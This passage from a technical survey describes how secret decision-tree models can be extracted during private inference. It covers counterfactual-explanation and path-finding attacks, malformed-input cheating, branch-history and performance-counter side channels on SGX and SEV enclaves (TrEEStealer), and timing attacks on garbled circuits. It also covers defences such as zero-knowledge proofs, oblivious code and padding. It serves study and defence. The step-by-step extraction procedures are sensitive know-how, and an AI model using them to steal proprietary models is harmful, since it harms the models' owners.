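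For the toy tree, the center is (50, 50), which gives C, and the nearest input with a different prediction is (49, 50). The attacker learns from this that there is a split at x1 = 50. The right-hand part contains no counterfactual, so it is all C. In the left-hand part, the center is about (25, 50), which gives B, and the counterfactual is (25, 19), which reveals the split at x2 = 20. Two more requests confirm that both remaining parts are uniform, bringing the total to five requests instead of 28 queries.

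If the first explanation had changed x2 instead, the attacker would have split on x2 first and then found the split at x1 = 50 in both parts. That would have taken seven requests and produced the three-node tree. The attack guarantees 100% fidelity, but not the original topology.

The worst-case number of requests is 2 × (s₁ + 1) × (s₂ + 1) × ... − 1, where s₁ is the number of different thresholds on x1, s₂ the number on x2, and so on. Someone who already knew the model could verify it with one more request than twice the total number of thresholds. For the toy tree, the worst case is 7 requests and verification takes 5. For ten features with nine thresholds each, the worst case is about 20 billion and verification takes 181. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that divides the space in this way can improve on their worst case. Their attack can stop early and produce a usable but imperfect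 copy.

The counterfactual attack can also copy a forest's predictions, because they divide the input space into boxes, as a single tree's do. The copy is one large tree, so only the individual trees stay hidden. Sander and colleagues note that many people regard ensembles as a practical defense, because the client sees only the combined answer and earlier attacks could not separate the trees.

The tree's owner may be unable to withhold explanations altogether, since rules such as Article 13 of the EU's AI Act require transparency. Computing the explanations under encryption would protect the client's input but not the tree, because the client must be able to read them.

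### Limits for a server that cannot read the queries

An ordinary prediction service can check its queries for signs of extraction. The queries in the toy example would be easy to recognize because they change one feature at a time and use binary search to find a threshold. In private inference, the server receives only ciphertexts or random-looking shares, so the tree's owner can't see such patterns in the client's inputs.

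The owner can still count queries, charge for them and return less detailed answers. Ma and colleagues exclude model-inversion attacks, which infer sensitive data from a model's answers, because they say measures such as rate limits can reduce them. Kiss and colleagues also exclude black-box attacks, and cite work showing that repeated queries can recover a model's parameters.

Rate limits slow extraction, but they also affect honest clients. With a limit of 100 queries a day, the 28,088 queries for the appliances tree would take 281 days, or about a month for someone with ten accounts. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the queries would cost $14. To raise that to $10,000, the owner would have to charge about 36 cents per prediction.

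The slowness of private inference itself limits extraction. The semi-honest protocol of Wu and colleagues took about 4 seconds to evaluate a house-price tree, so 28,088 consecutive queries would take 32 hours. But most of this research aims for faster protocols, which also speed up extraction.

Less detailed answers avoid some of these problems, because the owner can change the leaf values in advance without seeing any queries. Sander and colleagues say that withholding confidence scores can effectively prevent the 2016 attack, and their results for classification trees largely support this. This defence helps less with regression trees, whose predictions usually identify the leaf anyway. An owner could round predicted house prices to the nearest $10,000 so that more leaves share a value, but this would make the predictions less useful.

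Wu and colleagues recommend privacy-aware training, such as training with differential privacy, to reduce what answers reveal about the people in the training data. This does not prevent a client from finding the tree's thresholds.

### Malformed input

Path-finding uses only valid inputs. A client who breaks the rules can learn about the thresholds more directly, as the comparison method of Wu and colleagues illustrates. For each encrypted binary digit of the client's feature x, the server computes

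z_i = x_i − y_i + g + 3 × (number of earlier positions where x and y differ),

where y is the threshold and g is +1 or −1, depending on the server's coin. Because the server blinds and shuffles the results, the client sees only whether one of them is zero. For an honest client, that happens half the time whatever the threshold.

The server cannot see whether the encrypted digits really are 0 or 1. Suppose the features have six binary digits, so that the toy tree's thresholds are 110010 (50) and 010100 (20). For each feature, the client sends the "digits" 2, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000. For the leading position, the server computes 2 − y₁ + g:

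| Leading digit of the threshold | g = +1 | g = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as in 50 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, as in 20 | 3 | 1 |

The other digits are so large that their positions can never give zero. A zero appears half the time for the node with threshold 50 and never for the node with threshold 20. A client that sees a single zero knows that the threshold is at least 32. If ten queries produce none, the client can conclude that the threshold is below 32, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing a leading 1.

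To find the next digit, the client sends the correct leading digit, then a 2, then large numbers. The client can also learn which feature each node tests. If it sends only large numbers for x1, the nodes that test x1 never return a zero, while the others do half the time. Since the results arrive node by node in the same order, the client can gradually list every node's feature and threshold, even if all the leaves share two labels. This example follows from the published formula and is not a demonstrated attack, but Wu and colleagues warn that replies to such input could reveal information about thresholds.

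Their semi-honest protocol has another weakness. In the last step, the client fetches a leaf by oblivious transfer, but nothing forces the client to choose the leaf that its input reached. In the earlier example with random flips, the leaves were in the order C, C, A, B and the input (30, 25) led to the fourth. A dishonest client could fetch the third instead and learn that A is on the other side of the last test. By repeating the query and leaving the path at a different level each time, it could learn which answers are on the other side of each test.

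The path-cost protocol, which Ma and colleagues credit to Tai and colleagues (2017), avoids this problem by letting the server compute the result. But the client has to report its share of each comparison, and it could lie. For the input (70, 25), lying about the root changes the answer from C to B, while lying about the second node doesn't change the answer. The client would learn part of the tree's topology, namely that the root is on its path and the second node is not.

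### Proofs, keys and their price

Wu and colleagues' version for malicious clients prevents both kinds of cheating. The client must attach a zero-knowledge proof to each encrypted bit, showing that the bit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. If any proof fails, the server stops. An input with 13 features of 64 bits each requires 832 proofs.

The server controls which leaf the client can read by giving every branch a random key and masking each leaf with all the keys on its path. The client receives only the key for the branch its input takes, because the server hides that key in a ciphertext readable only where the comparison gives zero. With the input (30, 25), the client gets the keys for the root's yes branch and the second node's no branch, which together unmask only leaf B.

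This version needs a complete tree, so the work it requires can double with every extra level. The path-cost protocol's version for malicious clients needs no padding. It uses the same proofs for the digits and also gives the client one key per comparison, but the client must send each key back encrypted.

Suppose the root's keys are 17 for yes and 42 for no, and the client holds 17. When the client returns its key, the server subtracts it from both, which gives the yes branch a cost of 0 and the no branch a cost of 25. To move to the other branch, the client would have to know 42. The client must also prove that it returned one of the two genuine keys. Otherwise it could return a wrong key for one node and learn whether that node was on its path by seeing whether the answer disappeared.

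| Protocol and tree | Semi-honest clients | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tree: breast cancer, 12 nodes, depth 8 | 0.5 s, 0.2 MB | 12.3 s, 8.2 MB |
| Complete tree: house prices, 92 nodes, depth 13 | 4.1 s, 1.9 MB | 357 s, 256 MB |
| Path costs: trees from real datasets | Under 2.5 s, under 1 MB | Under 8 s, under 2.5 MB |

The path-cost times cover only computation, while the others also include network time. The difference is still large enough to show that most of the extra time for the house-price tree comes from padding it to depth 13, not from the proofs.

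A protocol that visits one node per level gives the client more opportunities to cheat. It could use x1 = 30 at the root and x1 = 70 further down, and so follow a path that no real input takes. It could also alter its part of the encrypted tree between levels. Ma and colleagues close these gaps for complete trees in three steps:

- The client commits to all its features before the evaluation starts.
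- The server signs the client's share of every node.
- At each level, the client proves in zero knowledge that it is using the committed features and a share with a valid signature.

The garbled circuits and oblivious transfers must also withstand malicious parties. Ma and colleagues expect such defenses to be much less efficient inside garbled circuits than proofs tailored to homomorphic encryption. Kiss and colleagues found that protocols combining garbled circuits with homomorphic encryption were among the fastest they tested, but left protecting them against malicious clients to future work.

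### Why ordinary queries still work

The definition of security explains why these protections do not stop path-finding. In the ideal world that Wu and colleagues describe, a malicious client may give the trusted party any input it likes. The proof shows only that cheating in the real protocol gains the client nothing it could not get by choosing its input in the ideal world.

The malformed query fails that test, because no input x has the leading digit of a threshold as its prediction T(x). The 28 path-finding inputs pass it, because a client could submit all of them to the trusted party and receive the same 28 answers. The zero-knowledge proofs do not block these inputs either, since they show that each digit is 0 or 1 and do not cover how one query relates to the next.

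Malicious security does, however, limit how much a client can learn from one query. In the semi-honest protocol, a malformed query can return up to one bit about every node, or 92 bits for the house-price tree. With protection against malicious clients, a query returns only one prediction, which reveals at most 1.6 bits when there are three classes.

That makes a limit on the number of queries more meaningful. A client who knows that a tree has eight decision nodes, like the iris tree, still lacks about 151 bits of its split structure if the thresholds have 16 bits. With three classes, the client would need at least 96 queries to learn all those bits. But a limit that protects the structure may not protect the predictions. Sander and colleagues' rerun reached a fidelity of 0.95 on an iris tree of that size after 24 queries, whose answers carried at most 38 bits.

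## Enclaves: how branch history gives the tree away

Limiting queries works best when each query reveals only the answer, but the operator of a machine that runs a tree inside an enclave can learn more. Although the processor encrypts the enclave's memory, the branch an ordinary tree library takes at each split still depends on the input. An operator who can observe these branches can learn the tree without reading the memory.

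### What the host can watch

A program in an enclave still depends on the host (the operating system, or the hypervisor if the enclave is a whole virtual machine) for memory and processor time. The host allocates memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. It can't read an enclave's pages, but it can make the processor report when the program moves to a different one. It can also interrupt the program with a timer. Doing this after every instruction is called single-stepping.

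The enclave shares the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, with other programs. An attacker can fill the cache, let the enclave run and then check which entries have been replaced, which shows roughly what addresses the enclave used. The enclave also shares the branch predictor, which predicts the direction of each branch from a record of earlier ones. On some processors, the host can also read performance counters, which count events such as branches.

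All of these reveal the path a program takes but not the data it reads, and that can be enough to recover a model's parameters. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack that recovered every weight and bias in the first layer of a neural network from an SGX enclave, with an average error below 1%. The leak came from activation functions that access different memory for different inputs.

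Decision trees are an obvious target because evaluating one consists almost entirely of branching. *On the Challenges of Detecting Side Channel Attacks in SGX* (2022) shows that page tables and the cache can expose predictions, which are the client's secret, from enclaves running the tree routines of OpenCV, a widely used vision library. TrEEStealer, the attack by Sander and colleagues, targets the tree itself.

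### From turns to a tree

The attacker needs ordinary answers without confidence scores, the range of each feature and the turns the program takes. The attack begins with an input that turns left at every node. This gives a path of nodes whose tests are still unknown. The attacker then completes the nodes one at a time, always finishing a parent before its children:

1. Change one feature at a time to the other end of its range until the turn at the node changes. The node tests that feature.
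2. Find the threshold by repeatedly halving the interval in which the turn changes.
3. Add any new nodes that these queries have reached to the list.

Suppose again that the toy tree's features are whole numbers from 0 to 100. Low values lead to the left branch in this tree, so the attacker starts with (0, 0).

| Inputs | Turns | Answer | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Left, left | A | The root has a second node on its left, with leaf A below it |
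| (100, 0) | Right | C | The root tests x1, and leaf C is its right child |
| x1 = 50, 25, 37, 43, 46, 48, 49, with x2 = 0 | The first turn changes between 49 and 50 | A or C | The root's threshold is 50 |
| (0, 100) | Left, right | B | The second node tests x2, and leaf B is its right child |
| x2 = 50, 25, 12, 18, 21, 19, 20, with x1 = 0 | The second turn changes between 19 and 20 | A or B | The second node's threshold is 20 |

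Before trying x2 at the second node, the attacker has to rule out x1. The largest value of x1 that still reaches this node is 49. An input with x1 set to 100 would turn right at the root and never get there. The earlier query (49, 0) turned left at the second node, just as (0, 0) did, so the node doesn't test x1.

The attack takes 17 different inputs, while path-finding takes 28, and also recovers the topology. The three-node tree that gives the same answers would produce different turns. Its root tests x2, so changing x1 from 0 to 100 would leave the first turn unchanged.

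Repeated use of a feature shows up in the same way. Suppose the test x1 < 30 replaces leaf A, as in an earlier example. While the attacker searches for the root's threshold, every input with x1 below 50 also passes this third node. The input with x1 = 25 goes left there and the one with x1 = 37 goes right, so the attacker already knows that the third threshold lies between 26 and 37. Finding it takes four more queries instead of six. Sander and colleagues record such bounds for every node an input passes, whichever node the query was meant for.

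The number of queries grows as

l × (n + log₂(b/ε)),

where l is again the number of leaves, n the number of features and log₂(b/ε) the number of halvings in a binary search. A decision node needs at most about one query per feature to find out what it tests, followed by one such search. The cost of path-finding grows with l² × n instead. For the tree trained on CT slices, that is about 8 million, whereas l × n is only 33,840.

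### Perfect copies of ten trees

Sander and colleagues tried the search on the ten trees from their rerun of path-finding, and it reached a fidelity of 1.00 on all of them.

| Tree | Depth | Queries | Queries per decision node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 5 | 55 | 7 |
| Breast cancer | 7 | 305 | 16 |
| Parkinson's | 8 | 296 | 19 |
| Heart scans | 10 | 1,534 | 61 |
| Appliances | 17 | 4,090 | 26 |
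| Diabetes | 17 | 6,508 | 52 |
| EEG eye state | 19 | 5,896 | 26 |
| Musk | 19 | 9,858 | 86 |
| Spam | 29 | 12,165 | 59 |
| CT slices | 32 | 20,632 | 88 |

Copying the CT tree took the most queries per node, which fits its 144 features. The diabetes tree has only eight features, so most of its 52 queries per node must have been used to locate thresholds. With a limit of 100 queries a day, an attacker could copy the appliances tree in 41 days, instead of 281 with path-finding.

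A copied tree can have perfect fidelity, measured here on inputs distributed like the training data, even if its thresholds are off by as much as the resolution allows, as long as no test input falls between a copied threshold and the true one. The topology and feature assignment don't have this error because they come directly from the turns.

These figures describe the search procedure run as a stand-alone program. Sander and colleagues then combined it with two methods of reading turns from real processors.

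### Reading the turns on Intel and AMD processors

The Intel machine was a server with a Xeon 6520P running SGX. Each core of this processor keeps a register with small footprints of the last 194 jumps that programs took, and an enclave's footprints stay there after the enclave stops. The host can't read the register directly, so it has to infer the contents from how often the processor mispredicts branches in the host's own test code.

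With mlpack, an open-source machine-learning library, each decision node leaves nine footprints. Eight are the same at every node, and one depends on the turn. Exiting the library and the enclave adds 103 more, which push the oldest out of the register. The 91 that remain from the tree cover ten nodes and one further turn, so the attack works on trees up to eleven levels deep. Only the first four trees in the table are that shallow. Other researchers have published an extended way of reading the register that could lift this limit, but Sander and colleagues leave applying it to future work.

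On the AMD machine, an EPYC 7763, the tree ran in a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, the version of SEV that also protects memory integrity. The hypervisor detects when prediction begins by watching which pages the virtual machine uses. It then steps through the tree code one instruction at a time and reads two performance counters, one for conditional branches and one for branches taken. If only the first counter goes up, the program reached a conditional branch and did not take it.

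This method has no register to overflow, so it should work at any depth. Sander and colleagues demonstrated it on mlpack, OpenCV and emlearn, a library for small devices. The method requires the hypervisor to read a guest's performance counters, which AMD allows on processors up to the Zen 5 generation. Intel hides these counters from the host unless the developer built the enclave for debugging. The experiment also used isolated cores and a fixed clock frequency, but a hypervisor can usually arrange both.

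### How the compiler changes the leak

A programmer writes a split as "if the test holds, go left, else go right". A compiler can translate this in several ways, but it usually produces a conditional jump to the code for one of the two cases. In the other case, the program continues to the next instruction and often has to jump over the code for the jump case afterwards.

The Intel register records only jumps that the program takes. The attack therefore also needs the second jump, so that both cases leave a record. On AMD the conditional jump is enough, because the counters also count conditional branches that the program does not take. Some compilers calculate the result without branching.

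Sander and colleagues examined the libraries compiled with two common compilers, GCC 11.4.0 and Clang 12.0.1. The table shows where they found the jumps required for the attack.

| Library | Compiler and setting | Exposed on SGX | Exposed on SEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| mlpack 4.6.2 | GCC, no optimization | Yes | Yes |
| mlpack 4.6.2 | GCC, any optimization level tested | No | No |
| mlpack 4.6.2 | Clang, no optimization | Yes | Yes |
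| mlpack 4.6.2 | Clang, lowest optimization level | No | Yes |
| mlpack 4.6.2 | Clang, higher levels | Yes | Yes |
| OpenCV 4.12.0 | GCC or Clang, debug build | Yes | Yes |
| OpenCV 4.12.0 | GCC, release build | No | Yes |
| OpenCV 4.12.0 | Clang, release build | No | No |
| emlearn 0.21.1 | No optimization | Not tested | Yes |
| emlearn 0.21.1 | Higher levels | Not tested | Not tested |

An owner cannot tell from mlpack's source code whether the tree is safe from this attack. An optimized build of mlpack is exposed when compiled with Clang but not with GCC, while OpenCV's release build is exposed with GCC but not with Clang. A new compiler version could change whether a build is exposed, even if the library stays the same.

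A "No" in the table also applies only to this attack. A program that calculates the next position without branching still fetches the next node from memory, and a host that watches the cache may be able to tell which one.

The emlearn library turns the tree into program code, so the thresholds and the order of the nodes are part of the instructions rather than entries in a table that a general program reads. On SGX, the operating system loads an enclave's initial contents unencrypted, so to keep the tree secret, its owner has to send it afterwards over an encrypted connection. This is easier with a table of numbers than with compiled code.

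### Forests

A client who queries an ensemble sees only the combined answer, but the host can still observe which branches each tree takes. Sander and colleagues argue that an attacker could recover the features, thresholds and topology of every tree in a forest as before. The leaf values would be harder to find, because the answer does not show any single tree's output. They suggest guessing the labels and adjusting them until the copy's predictions match the original's. They expect few errors but did not test the attack on a forest.

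If a model adds up its trees' outputs, an attacker may be able to predict some answers with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model has two trees, and the branch history shows that an input reaches the first leaf of both. The model's answer is 11. A second input reaches a different leaf only in the first tree and gives 13. A third reaches a different leaf only in the second tree and gives 14. An input that reaches both new leaves must then give 13 + 14 − 11 = 16, which the attacker can predict without knowing the value of any single leaf.

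On the Intel machine, however, the register's limited size would become a problem much sooner with many trees than with one, because it holds only about eleven mlpack turns in total. If the enclave evaluated a hundred trees in a row, the register would hold only the end of the run, perhaps the last tree or two. The AMD method does not have this limit.

### What processor makers offer

ElAtali, Jekel and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Oblivious ML Accelerators using Hardware Security Extensions*, state that all commercial enclaves are vulnerable to side-channel attacks and that vendors treat such attacks as out of scope. In practice, this leaves programmers responsible for protecting code that branches on a secret. Vendors respond differently to attacks that trick the processor into exposing enclave data during speculative execution, which break the isolation that enclaves promise. Law, Leung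 and colleagues (2020), in *Secure collaborative training and inference for XGBoost*, note that vendors typically patch these promptly.

Some hardware features would still make TrEEStealer harder to carry out. AMD has proposed virtualizing performance counters, which may limit how much the hypervisor can see of a guest's counter values, but Sander and colleagues report that this is not yet widely used. Even without the counters, a hypervisor could try to tell instructions apart by how long each interrupt takes. On Intel processors, clearing or isolating the branch predictor whenever an enclave stops would remove the traces left by its branches, but current SGX systems do not offer this.

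Other features help an enclave notice that someone is interrupting it. AMD's SecureTSC gives a virtual machine a clock that the hypervisor can't manipulate, so the guest can detect unusually frequent interrupts. Intel's AEX-Notify lets an SGX enclave run its own code after an interruption. Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) covers AEX-Notify, and its latest revision adds TDXdown, a single-stepping attack on TDX, Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines.

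Detection alone is a weak defense if the attacker can repeat a run many times. The attacks in *On the Challenges of Detecting Side Channel Attacks in SGX* extract only a little information in each of many runs, so the program's performance hardly changes and existing detectors do not raise an alarm. Against a tree, the host could send the same input repeatedly and observe one branch each time. For a tree of depth 10, this would take about ten times as many queries.

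### Evaluating a tree without branches

A more thorough defense is data-oblivious code, which takes the same branches and accesses the same memory whatever the secret data is, so the host sees the same thing for every input. Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues designed data-oblivious versions of several machine-learning algorithms, including decision trees, in *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (2016). Law and colleagues follow their method for predictions in Secure XGBoost, a version of the XGBoost library for enclaves.

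The program stores each level of the tree as an array. At each level it reads all the nodes and keeps only the one it needs. To make this work for the toy tree, the owner adds a dummy node as the root's right child, so that the levels contain one node, two nodes and the four leaves A, B, C and C.

| Step | What the program reads | Input (30, 25) | Input (70, 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the root | The root and both features | 30 < 50, so left | 70 ≥ 50, so right |
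| Select a node on the next level | The second node and the dummy | Masks 1, 0 keep the second node | Masks 0, 1 keep the dummy |
| Test that node | Both features | 25 ≥ 20, so right | Always left |
| Select a leaf | A, B, C and C | Masks 0, 1, 0, 0 keep B | Masks 0, 0, 1, 0 keep C |

A mask works like multiplication by 1 or 0. If the dummy's threshold is 77, the program calculates 1 × 20 + 0 × 77 for the first input and 0 × 20 + 1 × 77 for the second. Law and colleagues use processor instructions that copy a value only if a condition holds and never jump. The selection happens in registers inside the processor, where the host can't observe it.

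The program has to read both features at each test for the same reason. If it read only x2, the address would reveal which feature the node tests. Law and colleagues' brief description covers node selection and the comparison, but not how the program fetches the feature.

Their guarantee assumes that the host can distinguish cache lines (typically 64-byte blocks) but not addresses within a line. The program can therefore save time by accessing each line once instead of each entry. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can distinguish addresses within a line.

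Oblivious code can also evaluate every test in the tree and combine the outcomes at the end, as homomorphic encryption does. The formula from the earlier section also works on unencrypted numbers inside an enclave. *EnclaveTree* (2022), another oblivious design, handles trees that keep learning from a stream of new data. It also criticizes many cryptographic schemes for leaking tree structures. Sander and colleagues name EnclaveTree and Secure XGBoost as the kind of design that would prevent their attack.

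### What stays visible, and what it costs

The host can still bound the tree's depth by counting the levels the program processes, and bound the number of nodes by measuring how much memory the program reads at each level. It can probably also learn the number of features and trees. An oblivious enclave therefore leaks much the same information as a cryptographic protocol, and padding can hide the exact numbers in both.

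Padding to a complete tree is again practical only for shallow trees. At depth 5, the program reads 63 nodes and leaves, while an ordinary program reads at most 6. The Boston house-price tree would require more than 2 billion reads. An owner could instead use the array from Bai and colleagues' protocol, in which every leaf points back to itself, and read the whole array at each step. The Boston tree's array has 851 entries, so a prediction would take about 26,000 reads. A modern processor should do this in well under a millisecond, far faster than any of the cryptographic schemes.

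Published measurements mostly concern training, which has to hide how every record moves through the tree. Law and colleagues trained models on 100,000 synthetic records with 126 features. Moving XGBoost into an SGX enclave made training 4.5 to 5.1 times slower, and making the code oblivious slowed it by a further factor of 16.7 to 178.2. Together, the two changes made training at least 75 times slower than with the ordinary library. These factors are a poor guide to the slowdown for predictions, because each prediction involves only one input and a fixed set of nodes.

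An owner who trains the tree in an enclave may need to accept that overhead anyway. Law and colleagues note that ordinary training leaks the feature chosen at each node, so the host could learn part of the split structure before the first client sends a query. Their version, Secure XGBoost, adds a whole level at a time and always builds a full tree, including dummy nodes. Several companies have adopted it, including Ant Financial, which used it in production to assess loan risk.

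### What constant-time code needs besides masks

Law and colleagues exclude timing attacks. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) includes them and shows how much more work this requires of the programmer. It trains boosted trees with differential privacy on sensitive records. It chooses the splits at random and treats them as public, so it protects the training data but not the tree. But many of the problems it solves would also affect a program with a secret tree.

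Kirschte and colleagues trained large ensembles on datasets of about three records and measured only the total running time. From this they could detect one additional record in 29% of cases, with false alarms in only 0.2%, even though the trained model itself satisfied a strict privacy guarantee.

Part of the work is familiar. MammothDP reads every record in a fixed order, evaluates every test in a tree and uses masks to discard what it does not need. The rest concerns leaks that remain after the branches have gone:

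- **Arithmetic.** A processor can take much longer to multiply numbers very close to zero. On one Intel chip, such a multiplication can take more than 200 clock cycles instead of 4. MammothDP replaces ordinary floating-point operations on secret values with slower routines built from simple integer operations. In a private prediction service, the secret values would include thresholds and leaf scores.
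- **Random numbers.** Common methods of generating noise branch or look up tables according to the number they produce. An attacker who observes this can subtract the noise again, so MammothDP uses a generator that always does the same work.
- **Length of the data.** More records take longer to process, and no fixed amount of padding hides the number of records from an attacker who can choose larger datasets. MammothDP pads to a random length, which typically varies by about 5,000 records. For a tree, the corresponding secret is the number of nodes, but there the owner can choose a fixed upper limit.
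- **Compilation.** A compiler can put branches back into code that the programmer wrote without them. Kirschte and colleagues therefore tested the finished program with Microwalk, a tool that records every branch and memory access for different inputs and compares the records.

Microwalk found no differences across 100 random inputs for each component. The test examines the program that actually runs, but it doesn't prove the result for every input. An owner could run the same test on a tree library, and it would probably reveal the difference between the two compilers in the table above.

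MammothDP also deals with restarts. An enclave must save its state on a disk the host controls, and the host can later give it an older copy. If the saved state includes a query count, the host could reset the count and exceed the limit. A previous defense updated its record only after a computation finished, so an attacker could watch the computation, stop the enclave just before the end and restart it.

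Kirschte and colleagues write a marker for the new input to a separate security chip before the computation begins. After a crash, the enclave can only rerun that input with the same random numbers, so the host sees nothing new. The protection takes about 5 seconds per training call. That delay is acceptable for training but hardly for individual predictions, so a prediction service would have to apply the protection to whole batches of queries.

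The hardened training code ran 1.6 to 69.4 times slower than the original. Training one tree on a million records took about 8 seconds.

### Leaks that oblivious code can leave open

Data-oblivious code blocks TrEEStealer because the path through the tree no longer appears in the program's branches, but it does not necessarily hide the values the program calculates with. Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2022) manipulated settings that control how a processor reports unusual floating-point results, and used them to recover numbers that an enclave was multiplying. Five of the seven SGX software environments they studied were affected. An oblivious tree that multiplies secret leaf scores by masks in floating-point arithmetic could have a similar weakness, but MammothDP's integer routines should avoid it.

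Encrypted memory can also leak. In some enclaves, the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and the hypervisor can see the ciphertext. Suppose an oblivious program stores the outcome of each test at one fixed address. The input (0, 0) turns left twice in the toy tree, so the ciphertext after the second test equals the one after the first. For (30, 25), which turns left and then right, the two ciphertexts differ. The host can therefore tell the inputs apart even though the program behaves identically in both cases.

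*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of leak to steal neural networks from enclaves. The recovered weights gave models with a test accuracy of 77% to 97%. Neither this attack nor the one by Alder and colleagues targeted decision trees, so both are reasons for caution but not evidence that an oblivious tree has been broken. A programmer can reduce the ciphertext leak by keeping secrets in registers or by mixing fresh random numbers into every stored value.

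Hardware could also enforce obliviousness, so that a mistake by a programmer or compiler causes an error instead of a leak. BliMe, an experimental processor, marks secret data and everything calculated from it. If a program uses a marked value to choose a branch or a memory address, the processor stops the program. Ordinary code for the toy tree would fail at the first test, because x1 is marked. BliMe slows programs by about 8% on average. ElAtali and colleagues extend it to hardware for neural networks, with an overhead of 4.4% in a large configuration.

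The extension protects the client's input but leaves the model unmarked, so it would need changes before it could hide a tree. Its hardware also does not allow a program to combine data marked as belonging to different owners, but private inference with a secret tree has to compare one party's feature with another party's threshold.

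## Timing and power leaks from machines that run the cryptography

Cryptographic protocols also compare one party's feature with the other party's threshold. In most of them, the server does its part on an ordinary processor and holds the tree unencrypted. The security proofs do not rule out leaks through the server's running time or power consumption. No published attack appears to have used such leaks to recover a whole tree from a running PDTE protocol, so the evidence comes from attacks on the protocols' building blocks and on trees that ran without cryptography.

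### Why branch history is not enough

Many two-party and homomorphic schemes run the comparison at every decision node, and the server never sees the outcomes, so its program cannot branch on them. A host that recorded every branch, as in TrEEStealer, would get the same record for the inputs (30, 25) and (70, 25).

But the record could differ from one tree to another. In a digit-by-digit comparison, the server calculates under encryption whether each binary digit of the client's number differs from the threshold's digit. If the threshold's digit is 0, the result is the client's encrypted digit. If it is 1, the server subtracts the encrypted digit from 1. A program that skips unnecessary subtractions makes three for a threshold of 50 (110010 in binary) and two for a threshold of 20 (010100). An owner who tests for leaks should therefore compare runs with different trees of the same size, as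 well as runs with different inputs.

### Stopping at the leaf

A larger leak occurs when the server saves work by stopping as soon as the input reaches a leaf. Suppose each comparison in the toy tree takes one second. The reply to (70, 25) arrives after one second and the reply to (30, 25) after two. The client needs only a clock and ordinary queries to find the root's threshold. It repeatedly halves the interval for x1 until it finds that the reply time changes between 49 and 50.

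The time helps the client most when leaves share a label. Path-finding missed the middle leaf of the tree that returns "no" for x1 below 30, "yes" from 30 to 49 and "no" from 50 upward. If the root tests x1 < 50 and its left child tests x1 < 30, then x1 = 0 takes two comparisons and x1 = 100 takes one. The client can tell from the difference in time that the two inputs reached different leaves, so it keeps searching. The client can also use the time to distinguish the toy tree from the three-node tree that gives the same answers, since the three-node tree makes two comparisons for every input.

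Joye and Salehi avoided this leak in a 2018 protocol by padding the tree until it is complete. Every evaluation then makes exactly one comparison per level, and the client fetches each masked node by oblivious transfer. The running time reveals only the padded depth, which the client is allowed to know. But padding can greatly increase the number of ciphertexts the server sends. For a tree of depth 17 with 64-bit features, like Wu and colleagues' spam tree, the server sends 263,231 ciphertexts, although the tree has only 58 decision nodes.

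Joye and Salehi also removed a timing leak in the comparison. One number is smaller than another if it has a 0 and the other has a 1 at the first digit where they differ. In an earlier method by Veugen, the party with the first number therefore saves work by testing only the positions where its own digit is 0. That is one position for 0111 and three for 0001, so the time depends on the number. Joye and Salehi reverse the comparison when most digits are 0, which leaves at most half the positions to test, and then add unnecessary tests to make it exactly half, so both numbers take two tests.

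In *Enhanced Outsourced and Secure Inference for Tall Sparse Decision Trees*, Quijano, Halkidis and colleagues (2024) remove the padding to save time. They store each level of the tree on a separate server, called a level-site. Each site makes one comparison with the client's help and passes the position of the next node to the next site. A site that finds a leaf at that position returns the encrypted class to the client immediately. The table shows their average times over ten runs.

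| Level at which evaluation ends | Thyroid tree | Nursery tree | Spam tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 s | 0.66 s | 1.93 s |
| 4 | 1.77 s | 2.04 s | 3.94 s |
| 6 | Not reported | Not reported | 5.78 s |
| 9 | 4.15 s | 2.95 s | Not reported |
| 12 | Tree is not this deep | 5.65 s | Not reported |
| Any leaf, Joye and Salehi (estimated) | 3.28 s | 4.14 s | Not reported |

The saving is real because at least three quarters of the records used to train the thyroid tree end at level 2 or closer to the root. But this also means that an outsider who sees a query take four seconds learns that the patient belongs to an unusual minority.

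Quijano and colleagues acknowledge that a client can infer a leaf's level from the response time, though they do not report trying it. They suggest that a proxy add a random delay of at least 0.5 to 1 second, but a client can average out such a delay by repeating the query. If the delay varies evenly between 0 and 1 second, the average delay over 100 identical queries is typically within about 0.03 seconds of its expected value, much less than the nearly half a second that one level of the thyroid tree takes.

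The client may not need to measure time, because it takes part in the comparison at every level and can count the comparisons. A delay at the end does not change that count. Quijano and colleagues also suggest sending a dummy value through the remaining levels. This would hide the count if each remaining site also ran a comparison with the client and the answer came only at the end. Every query to the thyroid tree would then take about 4.15 seconds, longer than their estimate for Joye and Salehi's protocol.

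### Reading the garbler's input from the clock

The garbler of a garbled circuit picks two keys for every wire and, for each of its own input bits, sends the evaluator the matching key. In PDTE, the server is often the garbler, and its input bits include the tree's thresholds whenever it enters them directly into a comparison circuit.

Hashemi, Forte and Ganji, in *Time Is Money, Friend! Timing Side-channel Attack against Garbled Circuit Constructions*, present Goblin, an attack that recovers these bits from the time the garbler takes. It exploits a popular optimization called free-XOR, in which the two keys of every wire differ by the same secret number R. For an input bit of 0, the vulnerable programs use the first key as it is. For a 1, they also fetch R from memory and combine it with the key, which takes slightly longer. The attack has four steps:

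1. Fill the processor's cache with junk, so that fetching R from main memory takes much longer.
2. Record the processor's cycle count before and after it garbles each gate connected to an input.
3. Separate the gates by type and rescale their times, because an AND gate takes far longer than an XOR gate.
4. Sort the times into two groups with a standard clustering algorithm. The group that contains the longest time represents the 1s.

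The threshold 50 is 110010 in binary, so the rescaled times would be long, long, short, short, long, short. The attacker needs only one run and no practice on a similar machine.

Hashemi and colleagues tested circuits for encryption, hashing, multiplication, addition and counting differing bits. With enough random inputs, the average share of correct bits settled at around 97% for 128-bit addition and bit counting, and was lower for multiplication. Without the cache step, the results for two of the three frameworks they attacked could fall to nearly 50%, no better than guessing.

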